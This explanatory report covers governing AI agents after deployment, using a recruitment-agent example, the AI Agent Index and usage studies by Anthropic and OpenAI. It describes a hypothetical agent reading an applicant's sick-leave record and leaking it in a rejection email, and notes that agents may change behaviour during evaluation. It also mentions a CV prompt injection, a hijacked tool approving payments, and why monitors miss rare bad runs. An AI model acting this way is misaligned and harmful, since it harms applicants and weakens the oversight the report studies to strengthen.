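# Governing AI agents after deployment: behaviour, data flows and compliance records

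## What agents add to the governance of AI models

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling other software, with little human approval between steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write code and screen job applications. Each agent relies on a model, a trained network (usually a large language model) that produces text in response to text. The agent's maker has often licensed that model from another company. Much of the debate about AI safety concerns how the model's developer trained it, how it performs in tests and whether it is fit for release. Approving a model does little to resolve the further problems that agents raise once they are in use. Agents send emails and change records, they read and pass on personal data, and their makers keep altering them after customers have approved them.

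### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an explainer from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. It divides an agent into four parts: the model; a harness, which is the instructions and guardrails the model operates under; tools, such as email or a calendar; and an environment, which determines where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach.

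The model does not carry out actions itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version when the prompt grows too large, so later steps may rely on a condensed record of earlier ones.

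A recruitment agent makes a convenient running example. Suppose an employer has bought one from a software company, and a recruiter asks it to find the five best applicants for a post as payroll manager and invite them to interview. A run might go like this:

1. The harness builds the prompt from the software company's instructions, the tool list, the recruiter's request and a note from an earlier session, according to which this recruiter prefers people with five years' experience.
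2. The model produces a plan and a first tool call, for the CVs in the applicant database. The harness fetches them and adds them to the prompt.
3. Two applicants turn out to work for the employer already. The model requests their entries in the staff database, and the harness supplies those as well.
4. The model ranks the applicants, drafts the invitations and calls the email tool to send them.
5. The model writes a closing message to the recruiter, and the harness saves whatever may be useful next time.

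The note in the first step is an example of agent memory, which is information that an agent stores in one session and uses in later ones. A trace is the ordered record of the whole run, with its inputs, tool calls, results and approvals. The model produced the third step because of what the CVs contained, and no programmer wrote it.

Vendors already sell products of this kind. According to *Meet Talent Acquisition Agent* (2026), Workday's agent finds and grades candidates, brings up past applicants, books interviews and automates messages to candidates, while the recruiter decides who moves forward. Computer Weekly reports that LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant also leaves the final decision to the recruiter and is designed to retain the recruiter's preferences between sessions.

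### What approving a model settles

A model is fairly stable once released. Its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay fixed until the developer issues a new version, so the developer can test it, publish the results and document the training. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another company's general-purpose model creates two regulated objects under the EU AI Act, the model and the agent, often with a different company answerable for each. The model's developer supplies technical documentation, and the agent's provider must account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. This documentation is not enough to assess the agent, because the agent's risk class depends on what it is used for. In the paper's survey of uses, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk under the Act and one that summarises meeting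 notes is not, though both may run on the same model.

Tests before release are also less reliable for agents. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, consider many existing evaluation practices ill-suited to systems that act on their own over time and pursue open-ended goals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Anthropic remarks that policy discussion centres on the model even though an agent's behaviour depends on all four parts. Anthropic sells both models and agents and so has a stake in what the rules cover, but the point holds regardless, because an agent with a sound model can still act carelessly if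 its tool permissions are poorly set.

### Three tasks that remain after approval

Someone has to watch individual runs, because the same agent can act lawfully in one and unlawfully in the next. Suppose on Monday an employer's recruitment agent looks up an internal applicant's job title and length of service, ranks her third and invites her to interview. On Tuesday a recruiter makes the same request for a similar post. This time the agent also retrieves her absence record, ranks her lower because of a long sick leave, and mentions the leave in the rejection it sends to her outside recruitment consultant. Both runs were within the agent's permissions, because the employer had allowed it to send email and to read the staff database, which holds all of these records. The second run very likely breaks data protection and discrimination law, while the first may be lawful.

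Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the difficulty lies in the path, the sequence of steps an agent takes on a given run. They point out that a database read is harmless by itself, but a database read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak, which an inspector who looks at either step alone will miss. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, identical requests can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random, the text already in the prompt differs, and inputs from the environment change. Some of those inputs may be hostile. In a prompt injection, the agent mistakes text in the material it reads for an instruction. A job applicant could try this by adding a line of white text at the bottom of a CV.

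Human approval catches only part of this. The recruiter who signs off a shortlist sees five names but not the absence record. Kaptein and his co-authors make the same objection in general terms, arguing that an approver judges the proposed action, while the steps that led to it may already contain the violation. Anthropic also found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests, and its coding agent now offers a mode in which the user reviews a whole plan at the start. This reduces the number of approvals, but it helps less with a step like the request for the staff records, which the agent added only after it had read the CVs.

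The second task is to trace data. Training documentation covers the data a model learned from, but not what an agent reads at work. An agent can draw on very many sources. *Recruiters may soon stop searching for candidates* (Business Today, 2026) reports that LinkedIn is building connections to hundreds of applicant tracking systems so that its assistant can use their applicant and CV data alongside LinkedIn's own. Workday's agent brings up past applicants, who gave their details for a different vacancy.

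It is harder to govern how an agent combines data than which data it can access. A gap in a CV, a block of calendar entries and a change of working hours may each look harmless but together reveal an illness. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put two open questions to the public: how to rate the sensitivity of data once an agent has aggregated it, and how to tell whether the user may see the combined answer. Nannini and colleagues want providers to begin with a complete inventory of what the agent does in the outside world, which systems it connects to, where the data travel and whom its actions affect. Such an inventory is useful, but even if it lists every database the agent can reach, it cannot list every combination of data the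 model will assemble. Identifying those combinations requires records from the runs themselves.

Thirdly, the compliance file has to keep up with an agent that changes. The best-documented case comes from a coding agent. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company traced weeks of complaints to three alterations:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and it reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
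- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every turn thereafter, so the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

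Code reviews, automated tests and the company's own daily use all missed the bug, and several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction. Each change reached different users at different times, which made the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights were not affected. An auditor who held only the model's file would therefore have found nothing wrong. The harm here was poor code, the account is the company's own, and nobody alleged a breach of law. But a recruitment agent has the same changeable parts, and an instruction to be brief could remove the reasons from its rejection letters.

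An agent can also change without its provider changing it. Outside suppliers can alter the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation, which Bolin mentions because it slows Codex down. An agent's memory also changes, so after six months two recruiters at the same employer may in effect be using different agents. The EU AI Act has its own test for whether such a change calls for a new assessment.

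### The lifecycle and the division of evidence

An agent passes through design, approval, use, change and retirement, and it should go back to approval after a serious change. At every stage, several parties hold the evidence. The model developer trained the network. The agent provider built the agent and sells it under its own name. The deployer, here the employer, uses it under its own authority. Tool suppliers run the applicant database, the calendar and the email service. One company can fill more than one role, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. When four separate companies fill these roles for the recruitment agent, the evidence is typically divided among them as follows.

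| Stage | Model developer | Agent provider | Deployer (employer) | Tool supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Training documentation, model test results | Instructions, tool list, risk assessment | Description of the hiring process | Specification of each tool |
| Approval | Known limitations of the model | Test results for the whole agent | Permissions, reasons for approval | Access terms, security documents |
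| Use | Prompts and outputs, unless the customer has opted out of storage | Traces, if the agent runs on its servers | Recruiters' approvals, complaints, hiring outcomes | Logs of queries and sent emails |
| Change | Notices of new model versions | Release history, old and new instructions | New permissions and connected systems | Changes to tools |
| Retirement | Withdrawal date of the model | Remaining memory, proof of deletion | Cancelled credentials, applicants' files | Date of last access |

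The row for use has the most gaps. OpenAI lets customers choose zero data retention, and Bolin explains that the company then keeps a customer's decryption key but none of the customer's data. This protects applicants' privacy but leaves the model developer with nothing to show an investigator. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that tools may operate outside the agent's monitoring boundary. Codex, for example, confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, but tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own guardrails.

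Suppose the applicant whom the agent rejected on Tuesday complains. The employer has her letter and the email, the agent provider knows which instructions were in force that day, and the database supplier has a log entry for the absence record. Quite possibly nobody kept the full prompt that combined this information. An investigator would need all of these records, with consistent timestamps. The agent would also need its own identity in the logs, so that its queries do not appear under the recruiter's name.

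The retirement of agents gets little attention, although an unused agent may still hold working credentials. The six cyber agencies recommend that organisations keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key missing from it. Booth and colleagues suggest that an existing standard, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, could be used to create, update and revoke agent identities across systems. Neither measure erases what the agent has stored about applicants.

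### Whether ordinary software governance is enough

Much of this is familiar from corporate IT, and there is a respectable case that agents need old rules applied well. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and that organisations should manage the risks within established cyber security frameworks instead of setting up a separate discipline. They recommend familiar controls: giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it can work with, restricting it to approved versions of approved tools, logging what it does, widening its autonomy gradually, and keeping a way back to an earlier version. One of their scenarios involves a mistake that any competent auditor would have objected to twenty years ago. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the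 permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool and approves payments with the agent's privileges.

The NIST draft similarly proposes applying existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. The Claude Code episode can also be read as support for this view. Anthropic responded by tightening control of instruction changes, broadening its tests, rolling changes out gradually and requiring more staff to use the public version of the product, which are all ordinary change management measures. The recruitment agent could not have done any harm with the absence record on Tuesday if the employer had not let it read absence records.

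*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that existing controls presuppose a list of what the software may do, whereas an agent chooses its actions at runtime. An engineer can find every call a conventional service makes by reading its program, but an agent's model picks the calls and composes their contents during the run. The paper finds that each of the existing controls it examines fits agents poorly. Identity systems rely on someone registering a user or service beforehand, but an agent may exist for a single task. A gateway can permit or block access to the payments system, but the decision usually depends on the particular payment. When an agent works under a person's login, nobody can tell its records from that person's own. Finally, the company whose conduct is in dispute holds the logs.

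Kaptein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about five common controls: "all are useful, none are complete". Prompt instructions make violations less likely but don't rule them out. Access control can prevent violations, but it usually doesn't depend on what the agent did earlier in the run. Guardrails inside the agent share its weaknesses, content filters check only one message at a time, and human approval has the limits already described.

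Neither paper offers measurements. Kaptein and his co-authors, two of the three of whom work at the company Kyvvu, present a conceptual framework. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system from Aurite AI, where they both work, and state that they have not evaluated its results. Their system also draws heavily on older security practice, since it refuses any action that no policy permits and builds on an existing method for identifying software. Their approach is therefore closer to that of the cyber agencies than their rhetoric suggests. The agencies, for their part, concede that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always transfer to agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) had already taken the middle position, that agents need both new tools and extensions of existing ones, such as a link between agents and their users that builds on the login standard OpenID.

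There is still dispute over cases where the job requires every permission the agent has. If the recruitment agent also prepares job offers, for example, it needs salary records to set the offer at the right level and email to send it. Removing either permission would stop the work, but with both the agent can put one employee's pay into another person's letter. A rule against that has to take account of what the agent read before it wrote the letter. Some existing standards move in this direction, and the NIST draft lists one that can update its policies in response to events. But the draft still leaves open how to establish "least privilege" for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

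## The AI Agent Index: what the public can learn about agents in use

An employer comparing agents before a purchase, or an applicant who suspects that an agent turned her down, has to start with what vendors have published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, released in February 2026 by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and eight colleagues, is the most systematic collection of this material. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents and finds that developers publish a good deal about what their agents can do but very little about safety testing.

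### How the researchers chose and described the agents

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, the team began with 95 candidates found with AI search tools. They compared the list with other databases of agents and consulted two specialists in the Chinese market to avoid missing products there. To qualify, an agent had to pursue complex goals with little oversight, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change something in an outside system, and handle a range of related tasks. It also had to be publicly available and work off the shelf. Finally, it had to show its significance in one of three ways: public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belongs to certain industry bodies or has signed certain safety commitments. The team selected 12 chat agents, five browser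 agents, which click and type on web pages, and 13 enterprise platforms, which companies mostly use to build agents for their own workflows.

The AI Agent Index excludes agents made for a single domain, which limits its use to readers interested in hiring. Workday's agents were candidates but are not among the thirty agents it covers. The closest match to a recruitment agent is a general platform on which an employer could build one.

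Seven of the authors filled in the fields. Each took particular fields across all thirty agents to keep the labels consistent, and a second person reviewed every annotation. They disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 fields and settled these by discussion. They also had a language model search the web for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. Their sources were documentation, websites, demos, published papers and governance documents. They opened accounts where they could but ran no experiments, so an entry on how an agent identifies itself to websites relies on what the vendor or a third party has written about it.

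On December 12, 2025, the team sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by January 11. By publication, 23% of the companies had replied, and the team had received substantive comments on only four of the thirty agents.

The first edition covered more systems than the later one, in less detail. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, described 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, with 33 fields for each. Eighteen of the 67 came from academic groups, which probably explains why 36% of developers replied that time. The first edition also included niche products such as LinkedIn's hiring agents. Casper and colleagues found published results of internal safety evaluations for five systems, or 7.5%. The later edition also has five, but out of thirty systems, or 17%. This increase is not clear evidence of progress, because the second team selected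 for large companies and prominent products, so the two percentages describe different populations. The second team also kept only nine fields unaltered, so the percentages may not measure quite the same thing.

### Two ratings for one agent

The researchers rate an agent's autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At level 1, the user does the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2, they share the work, and at level 3, the agent takes the initiative and consults the user. At level 4, the agent returns to the user only when it is stuck or needs approval. At level 5, the user can only watch. The home page of the AI Agent Index lists chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at level 4 or 5.

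Enterprise agents have two ratings, 1–2 in design and 3–5 in deployment, because the user's role changes between the two. During design, an employee chooses the event that will start the agent, the actions it may take and its guardrails, perhaps with suggestions from an AI assistant. After deployment, a new email or a changed database record starts the agent, and on six of the thirty products it can then finish the task without anyone's involvement. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval for their actions by default, but a customer can also build one that starts automatically and works in the background without asking for approval. An HR manager setting up a recruitment agent could decide in one afternoon what happens to every CV that arrives over the following year. A rating based only on the design stage would make such a product seem much less autonomous than it is.

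### What developers disclose

Thirteen of the thirty agents have what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. Developers have disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of these: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even four is a slight overcount, because the evaluation on record for Claude Code is a section on agentic misuse in the system card (a developer's published safety report) for Opus 4.5, which is a model, not an agent. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), Staufer complains that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying language model.

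Of the thirty agents, 25 have no published internal safety results and 23 have no information on outside testing. That should leave seven with some information on outside testing, but the researchers count it as documented for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. But the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that an outside firm, SecureBio, tested the agent for biological risks. Either the count uses a stricter standard than the entries or the two are inconsistent.

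Monitoring is better documented, though unevenly. Users of ten agents can see the model's reasoning and a detailed trace of actions, and users of six more can see a summary of the reasoning but not the detailed tool calls. For twelve agents, the AI Agent Index found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many enterprise platforms, it could not determine whether customers can follow individual runs. Developers document a way to pause or stop twenty of the agents, but document none for four that act autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

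For 21 agents, the AI Agent Index found no default practice of telling people that they are dealing with AI. Websites are not much better informed. A browser sends a short label, the user-agent string, with each request. The site can check this label and the sender's internet address against lists that responsible operators publish. The developers of seven agents publish both. Six agents send labels resembling those of the Chrome browser from home or local addresses, so their traffic looks like a person's. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025, objecting that its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself in Amazon's shop.

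ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the thirty agents that cryptographically signs its requests. Websites check each signature against a key that OpenAI has published. Anyone can copy a label, but producing a valid signature requires OpenAI's private key. The signature identifies the product that sent the request, but not the user it was acting for.

### One entry from top to bottom

An employer could plausibly make the recruitment agent with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry begins with the commercial facts, which are easy to find. Microsoft released the product on October 21, 2024 and sells it to enterprises, either at $200 a month for 25,000 credits or pay-as-you-go. It advertises agents that query HR systems, file expense reports and deal with suppliers. Under governance, the annotators cite Microsoft's own Responsible AI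 Standard and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

The technical fields are less definite. The agents run on various models, including GPT-4 and Claude, and the selection changes with updates. They can read the web and an organisation's emails, chats and files, act inside Microsoft 365 applications, and have a memory. A job applicant could learn from this that a hiring agent might be able to read a manager's mailbox, but not whether her prospective employer's agent does, because the employer decides that. She also could not find out which model ranked her on a given day.

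The AI Agent Index rates the design tool 1–2 for autonomy and the finished agents 2–4. Two of the annotators' notes seem to conflict. According to one, the agent comes back to the user for confirmation, but according to the other, it seeks little feedback during the work in more autonomous uses. Presumably each is true of some configurations. The user can stop the agent at any time, and administrators can see usage statistics. In the field for traces, the annotators note only that it is unclear whether the models' reasoning is enabled, so the entry does not show whether anyone records the tool calls.

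Microsoft attaches a disclaimer to AI-generated content in its interface. Its standard assistant searches the web through Bing, whose crawler has its own label and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner states where bots may go. But a custom agent can use other search services or operate a browser directly, so how it appears to a website depends on how the customer set it up.

The safety fields contain the least information. The annotators wrote "None found" for both guardrails and sandboxing. Microsoft reports that it tested for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), harmful content and unsupported answers, that its staff staged attacks on the system, and that outside firms carried out penetration tests. It does not give the findings on the public page and refers readers to its Service Trust Portal. Most of these statements concern Microsoft 365 Copilot,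 the company's general assistant, so it is hard to judge how far they apply to agents that customers build. Microsoft has a reward scheme for people who report bugs. There is one known vulnerability, CVE-2025-32711, an injection flaw that could leak information over a network.

### What an empty field means

The annotators wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and kept "None" for a confirmed absence. The difference matters for the Copilot entry's field for traces, because a reader who took it to mean that nobody can reconstruct a Copilot agent's run would very probably have been wrong. An archived Microsoft notice, cloudscout.one's *MC1078680* (2025), announced a feature that displays what triggered a run, which actions the agent called, their inputs and outputs, and a transcript of each session. Microsoft planned to make it generally available on April 30, 2025,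 eight months before the date the entry describes. Microsoft's *New and improved agent evaluations computer use and advanced maker training* also mentions session replays, action logs and a connection to Purview, its compliance software.

In that case, the company had documented the safeguard and the researchers missed it. An undocumented safeguard is even harder to find, because only the developer can point it out, and few developers sent corrections. The researchers report that only one of the five Chinese agents has a published safety framework, but they acknowledge that the others may have frameworks that are not publicly documented.

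A missing outside test result is mildly bad news, because a company that paid for a test and did well has every reason to advertise it. A missing description of internal security controls is much weaker evidence, since such details also help attackers. Either way, a buyer cannot rely on a safeguard that the vendor will not show. A completed field doesn't prove much either. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry lists defences against prompt injection, then a few lines later records that Brave, a rival browser company, found a prompt injection vulnerability in the product. The entry does not make clear whether the defences or Brave's finding came first.

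The totals have also changed since Cambridge announced the study on February 20, 2026. At that time, it counted 198 empty fields out of 1,350 and known security incidents or concerns for five agents. The current figures are 227 and eight. In the announcement, browser agents had the largest share of missing safety information, at 64%, compared with 63% for enterprise agents. After the revision, enterprise agents have the largest share, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents. Both sets of figures describe the agents as of December 31, 2025, so the differences come from the annotations, and rankings based on one or two percentage points are not very reliable.

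### From an annual snapshot to a register

No later edition has replaced the AI Agent Index's *2025 Edition*, and its page still listed the same thirty agents in August 2026. The team promises to fix errors reported through a public form, but a corrected entry still describes the agent as it was in December 2025.

Some of the information became outdated within days. Digital Applied, a marketing agency that cites HubSpot's developer changelog, reports that HubSpot moved older agents in its Breeze Studio from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as of January 12, 2026. A few of HubSpot's agents stayed on their existing models. If the report is right, a record of the model made on December 31 was out of date before the study appeared. Copilot Studio has also changed. Help Net Security's *Microsoft turns Copilot Studio into an AI agent control center* describes support for business applications from Microsoft and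 its partners, through which teams can update records and approve requests. The entry's description of what the agents can do mentions only Microsoft 365 applications, so it is now too narrow.

More frequent editions would only partly help, because each entry describes a product, and one product may be the basis of thousands of different agents. A register would need one entry for every agent in service, and a person responsible for updating it. The six cyber security agencies intend such a register to expose unauthorised agents. To help an auditor as well, it would need at least the five items below. The right-hand column uses the example of a hypothetical employer that has built its recruitment agent in Copilot Studio.

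| Item | AI Agent Index entry for Copilot Agents | Employer's register |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Microsoft, as developer | The HR manager who answers for this agent |
| Version | Various models, which change with updates | Model version and instructions in force, with start dates |
| Tools | Microsoft 365 applications, optional outside connections | Applicant database (read), calendar (read and write), email (send) |
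| Permitted data | Web and organisational data | CVs for open posts; job titles and length of service of internal applicants; no absence records |
| Last review | None for any customer's agent; snapshot of December 31, 2025 | Date, reviewer and outcome |

The model version is the hardest item to keep accurate, because an employer cannot record a new version unless the supplier announces it. A duty to keep a register therefore achieves little unless suppliers also have a duty to give notice of changes. If the dates of the current version and the last review are both on file, an auditor can compare them. If the version is newer, nobody has assessed the agent in its present form.

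A register would not replace the traces, which the developer or the employer keeps private. An employer also has good reason not to publish the whole register, since a list of which agents can reach which systems could help an attacker. A short public extract listing each agent's owner, purpose, kinds of data and last review date would carry much less risk. The applicant could at least learn from it that the employer uses an agent to rank candidates, and whom to ask about it.

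## Anthropic's usage data: how a developer observes agents at work

The public documents behind the AI Agent Index contain little about what customers use agents for, how long they let them run without intervening or how often they stop them. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can measure all of this. OpenAI and Anthropic published such measurements in 2026, drawn from far more runs than an outside researcher could collect, though both were measuring products they sell.

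### What OpenAI counted in Codex

In *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyse the use of Codex up to June 11, 2026. They compare people with personal accounts, organisations that subscribe, and OpenAI's own staff, using automated classifiers so that no researcher reads the messages. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1. Fewer than 1% of individuals active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organisational users and almost all of OpenAI's staff. The researchers infer from these gaps that adoption depends on the workplace as well as the model, for instance whether the agent can access the relevant files and whether anyone is available to review its work.

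Two of its findings bear on supervision. More than 10% of users have three or more agents running at once at some point each week. Since the start of the year, the share of individual users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours has risen nearly tenfold. Someone with three long jobs running can hardly approve each step of all of them. OpenAI's staff also use Codex for recruiting and sales, so a tool that a company bought for its programmers could handle job applicants' files without anyone having assessed it for that use.

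The task lengths are the least reliable of these numbers. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model estimated them from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their queries, and such users may not be typical. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports 137-fold growth in non-developer users for individuals and 189-fold for organisations since August 2025, but growth that large usually means the starting number was small. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* notes that every figure comes from the company selling the product. The paper has academic co-authors, but OpenAI paid two of them as contractors to work on it.

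### How Anthropic analyses sessions that its staff do not read

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 18, 2026) examines more directly how people oversee agents. It uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end, and from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The API data covers thousands of customers and many kinds of agent, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same run, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the API.

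Claude reads each sampled tool call, along with the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, and estimates how risky the action is, how independently the agent is operating and whether a person is involved. It can also answer that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers then group similar actions into clusters and work with each cluster's description and average scores. If the recruitment agent ran on Claude, they might see a cluster about retrieving candidates' records for recruiters, but they would not see any candidate's name.

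This protects privacy but makes the results less accurate, because the researchers cannot open a customer's transcript to check a label. They validated the labels on internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always correct when it labelled an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled actions as having involvement when there was none, so the published rates of human oversight are upper limits. The system also discards any cluster with too few tool calls or too few customers, so a dangerous use by only one customer would not appear in the results.

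Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, a June 2026 follow-up, applies a similar method to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This time there was an independent check on the classifier. Claude Code automatically records whether a session added or deleted lines of code, and more than 90% of the sessions the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code showed such changes. A developer would have no comparable record for checking whether a rejection letter was fair. The study also inferred users' occupations in about 70% of sessions from file names, documents and vocabulary. No employee had to read a session for this, but a model still inferred personal information about users, and aggregating the results afterwards does not undo that.

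### Unattended work, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic measures unattended work by the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has barely changed. The study's headline result is that the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has since fallen slightly, which Anthropic suggests is because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks and because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

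The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust and a better product contributed, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than users give them. In support, it cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. Turn length is also a poor measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that divides a job among subagents may have shorter turns while doing more by itself.

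Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks that need more correction.

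Users mostly interrupted Claude to manage the quality of their own work. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Others already had the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. None of the common reasons was that Claude was about to harm somebody. A recruiter, for example, would notice that an agent was slow more readily than that it was acting unlawfully. The list of reasons is incomplete, however, and a correction may sometimes prevent harm.

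Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason, at 35% of these stops, is to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% are requests for approval before an action. Anthropic trains Claude to stop in this way and recommends that other developers do the same with their models, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the recruitment example, a pause would have helped on Tuesday only if the model had been unsure whether to open the absence record.

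In the June study, users make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt leads to about ten actions on average, and occasionally more than a hundred. This division of labour is sensible in programming. But in recruitment, choosing which records to open would presumably count as execution, and the absence record came in through that kind of choice.

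Anthropic argues from its February results that rules should not require a person to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data show that experienced users abandon step-by-step approval when they can, but the study did not compare the harm done with and without such approval, so it doesn't show that nothing is lost. People can also test and review software before release, which Anthropic concedes makes it unusually easy to supervise, but they have no comparable tests for a rejection letter.

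### Risky and irreversible actions

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, with the share falling from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

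The 0.8% share of irreversible calls amounts to about 8,000 tool calls in the sample. It does not measure how many runs include an irreversible step, because Anthropic sampled calls rather than runs, which gives long coding jobs more weight. If a recruitment agent makes 19 database and calendar queries and then sends one rejection in each run, only 5% of its calls are irreversible, but every run includes an irreversible step. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of all calls and no other field for more than a few per cent, so the average describes programming much better than hiring.

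Claude scored actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy, and most scored low for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Anthropic treats the scores as comparative because Claude used its general judgement rather than fixed criteria. Many of the riskiest clusters of actions look like security tests, and the company cannot tell whether the financial trades in its data took place.

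### What remains out of view

Usage data are good for establishing typical use and following trends. A laboratory test could not have shown that users double their rate of automatic approval as they gain experience. Large samples should also contain rare events. An event that occurs in one of every 10,000 tool calls would appear about 100 times in a million calls.

Anthropic cannot observe what happens outside the session, including whether anyone used the code that Claude wrote or whether it harmed people who never used the product, such as the applicant whom the agent rejected on Tuesday. If she complains, she will complain to the employer, and the model developer may never hear of it.

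A developer also has a limited view of other companies' systems. A person may later review the actions of an agent that looks fully autonomous from the API, while the reviewer of an agent that looks well supervised may approve everything without checking. Anthropic's data does not include agents built on another developer's model. The June study also leaves out non-interactive use of Claude Code, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This gap is serious because an agent that starts when a CV arrives and works in the background has no user there to interrupt it.

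Intent is hard to infer even from a complete transcript. A security tester and a thief may type the same request, and a recruiter who asks for absence records may be ranking candidates or processing someone's sick pay. A classifier working from the text alone has to guess the intent, and its guess goes into the statistics as a risk score.

### Finding one bad run in ten thousand

Usage studies estimate averages, and for that a moderately accurate classifier is good enough. Catching individual bad runs is much harder. Take a monitor that detects 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and suppose that one run in 10,000 is bad. Over a million runs, the result would be:

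| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

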